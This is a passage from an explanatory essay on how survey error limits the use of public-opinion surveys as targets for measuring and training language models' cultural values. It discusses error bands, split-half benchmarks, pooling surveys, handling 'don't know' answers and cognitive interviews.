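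| Use | Example | Difference in scale points | Survey error must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a skew | Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents on God | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Separating a good model from a poor one | GPT-5.4-mini (0.57) and Qwen 3.5 9B (1.01) | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Training | Ziaei's model before (0.69) and after (0.55) | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Ranking close rivals | GPT-5.4-mini (0.57) and GPT-4o (0.59) | 0.02 | 0.01 |

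The example for detecting a skew comes from Czolgowski and Iyasele and concerns a single question. The others are averages from Ziaei's study.

Noise in the models' own answers also makes rankings less reliable. The lean towards self-expression that Nguyen and Ahmad found doesn't depend on a neutral tone, because friendly or combative instructions generally pushed models further in that direction. The order of the models is much less certain, because a change of tone moved Mistral-7B about as far on the map as the 2.4 units that separated GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the self-expression axis.

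Training a model to match a survey tolerates more survey error than ranking models with similar scores, but only while the model is far from the target. Moving a model from 0.10 to 0.05 scale points from the survey result is certain to bring it closer to the true value only if the survey's error is below 0.025. The closer the match already is, the more accurate the survey must be to justify improving it. Developers can therefore reasonably use a survey to correct large mismatches, but they have a weak case for training until the model's distribution matches the survey's exactly.

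### Error bands

One repair is to give each target a range instead of a single figure, and to stop training once the model is inside it. Researchers already calculate such ranges for sampling error. Czolgowski and Iyasele repeatedly resampled the respondents in each demographic group. The 95% interval for a model's distance spanned about 0.30 of the scale for groups of ten people, but less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300. They used the lower end of the interval to choose which groups to train on, so that a small group with a few odd answers wouldn't qualify by chance.

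*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) uses a simpler benchmark, the distance between two random halves of the same human sample. On a scale measuring belief in a just world, the halves were 0.05 apart, while models averaged 0.19 from the human answers. On a scale of gut feelings towards racial groups, the figures were 0.03 and 0.07. Some model set-ups were no further from the human answers than the two halves were from each other, so a closer match would mean nothing for those set-ups.

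Noise can also make a perfect model look bad. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested whether the opinions of groups such as Black Republicans differ from the average by the sum of each trait's contribution. Because the groups are small, even a population that followed this rule exactly would pass the test only 49.3% of the time. Real Americans passed 44.4% of the time, or nine-tenths of what was possible. GPT-4o-mini passed 9.3% of the time on the same groups, out of a possible 29.7%.

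These ranges cover chance alone. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) discusses a study of American election polls from 1998 to 2014, in which the total error was about twice what the reported margins implied. It also repeats a warning that the factor of two doesn't generalise, because small, careful probability samples tend to have less total error than very large samples recruited in other ways. Pollsters can check their estimates against election results, but no such check exists for attitudes to divorce. In the Arab surveys, the disagreement of 16% was about five times what chance would produce, so doubling the margin would not have covered it.

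Even an incomplete uncertainty band can change conclusions. Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, re-examined two prominent studies that combined many surveys into yearly estimates of public support for democracy. One found that public support helps democracy last, and the other that support falls when democracy deepens. Both treated the estimates as exact. When Tai and colleagues carried the uncertainty through the same analyses, neither finding was statistically significant.

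### Dropping questions and combining surveys

A developer can leave out questions that fail a check, such as a test of measurement invariance or a comparison of translations. This removes some of the worst errors, but a question can pass and still be biased. The remaining questions may also measure something different from the full set. When Wightman and colleagues used a broad set of questions, a person's country explained at least about as much of the variation in alignment scores as 15 social characteristics did, for all ten models they tested. On the 21 portraits based on Schwartz's theory, country explained much less than those characteristics for most models. A developer who kept only the portraits, because they have the better record on invariance tests, would conclude that nationality matters less.

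A question that passes a check on average may not work for every model. The question on homosexuality had a low median noise-to-signal ratio of 0.57 in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to it had a standard deviation of 1.23 on the ten-point scale across different wordings of the instructions.

Combining surveys reduces only the errors that they don't share. For two surveys with errors of the same typical size:

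error of the average = error of one survey × √((1 + correlation of the errors) / 2)

If two surveys are each typically off by 0.10 and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by 0.07. If the errors correlate at 0.8, because both surveys use the same loaded word or alarm the same respondents, the average is off by 0.095. When Tai and colleagues enlarged their data by about a third, to 1,889 national surveys, their estimates became more precise but still supported neither finding. They suspect that the usual questions about democracy miss what matters, since the answers don't show whether respondents understand the term or would give up anything for it. If so, more surveys with the same questions wouldn't fix the problem.

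Pooling also requires many small decisions about how to code the answers. Hu, Tai and Solt argue in *Revisiting the Evidence on Thermostatic Response to Democratic Change* that published conclusions in this area depended on such choices. Publishing the disagreement between surveys along with their average would be sensible, because when two surveys differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the difference.

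### "Don't know" answers and local checks

The easiest repair is to keep "don't know" answers. In a correction published under the same title as their 2022 paper, Tai, Hu and Solt (2024) stopped deleting people who gave no answer. They ran the estimates under four assumptions about how these people would have answered and combined the results, so that non-response widened the range of uncertainty. They also removed 19 Pew samples that leaned towards cities. Their conclusions stayed the same, which showed that they hadn't depended on leaving these people out. The method can't identify people who made up an opinion on the spot, because the survey recorded them as having one.

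Local interviews can find errors that no statistical test detects. An interviewer asks a few people what they took a question to mean and why they chose their answer. If one person in ten misreads a question in the same way, 30 interviews chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9³⁰). Thirty interviews are too few to measure how common the misreading is, but enough to show that the question needs rewording or should be left out of the target. Interviews are less effective at finding answers given out of fear, because someone who misled the first interviewer may well mislead the second.

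Developers can also ask the public what a model should do, instead of inferring it from what people believe. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on principles gathered from the public. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, and its score on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.1% of the original. The bias test doesn't measure whether the people who contributed principles would approve of the model's answers. Participants in a deliberation could judge the answers after hearing arguments from several sides, though the organisers' choice of speakers and materials may sway them.

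Wightman and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of the values people expect language models to represent. Surveys like this have their own problems with translation and answer scales, but unlike the WVS and Pew questions, they provide evidence on the fourth premise. A devout Egyptian would give the same answer about the importance of God whether she wanted a chatbot to share her faith, explain it accurately or stay out of the matter.
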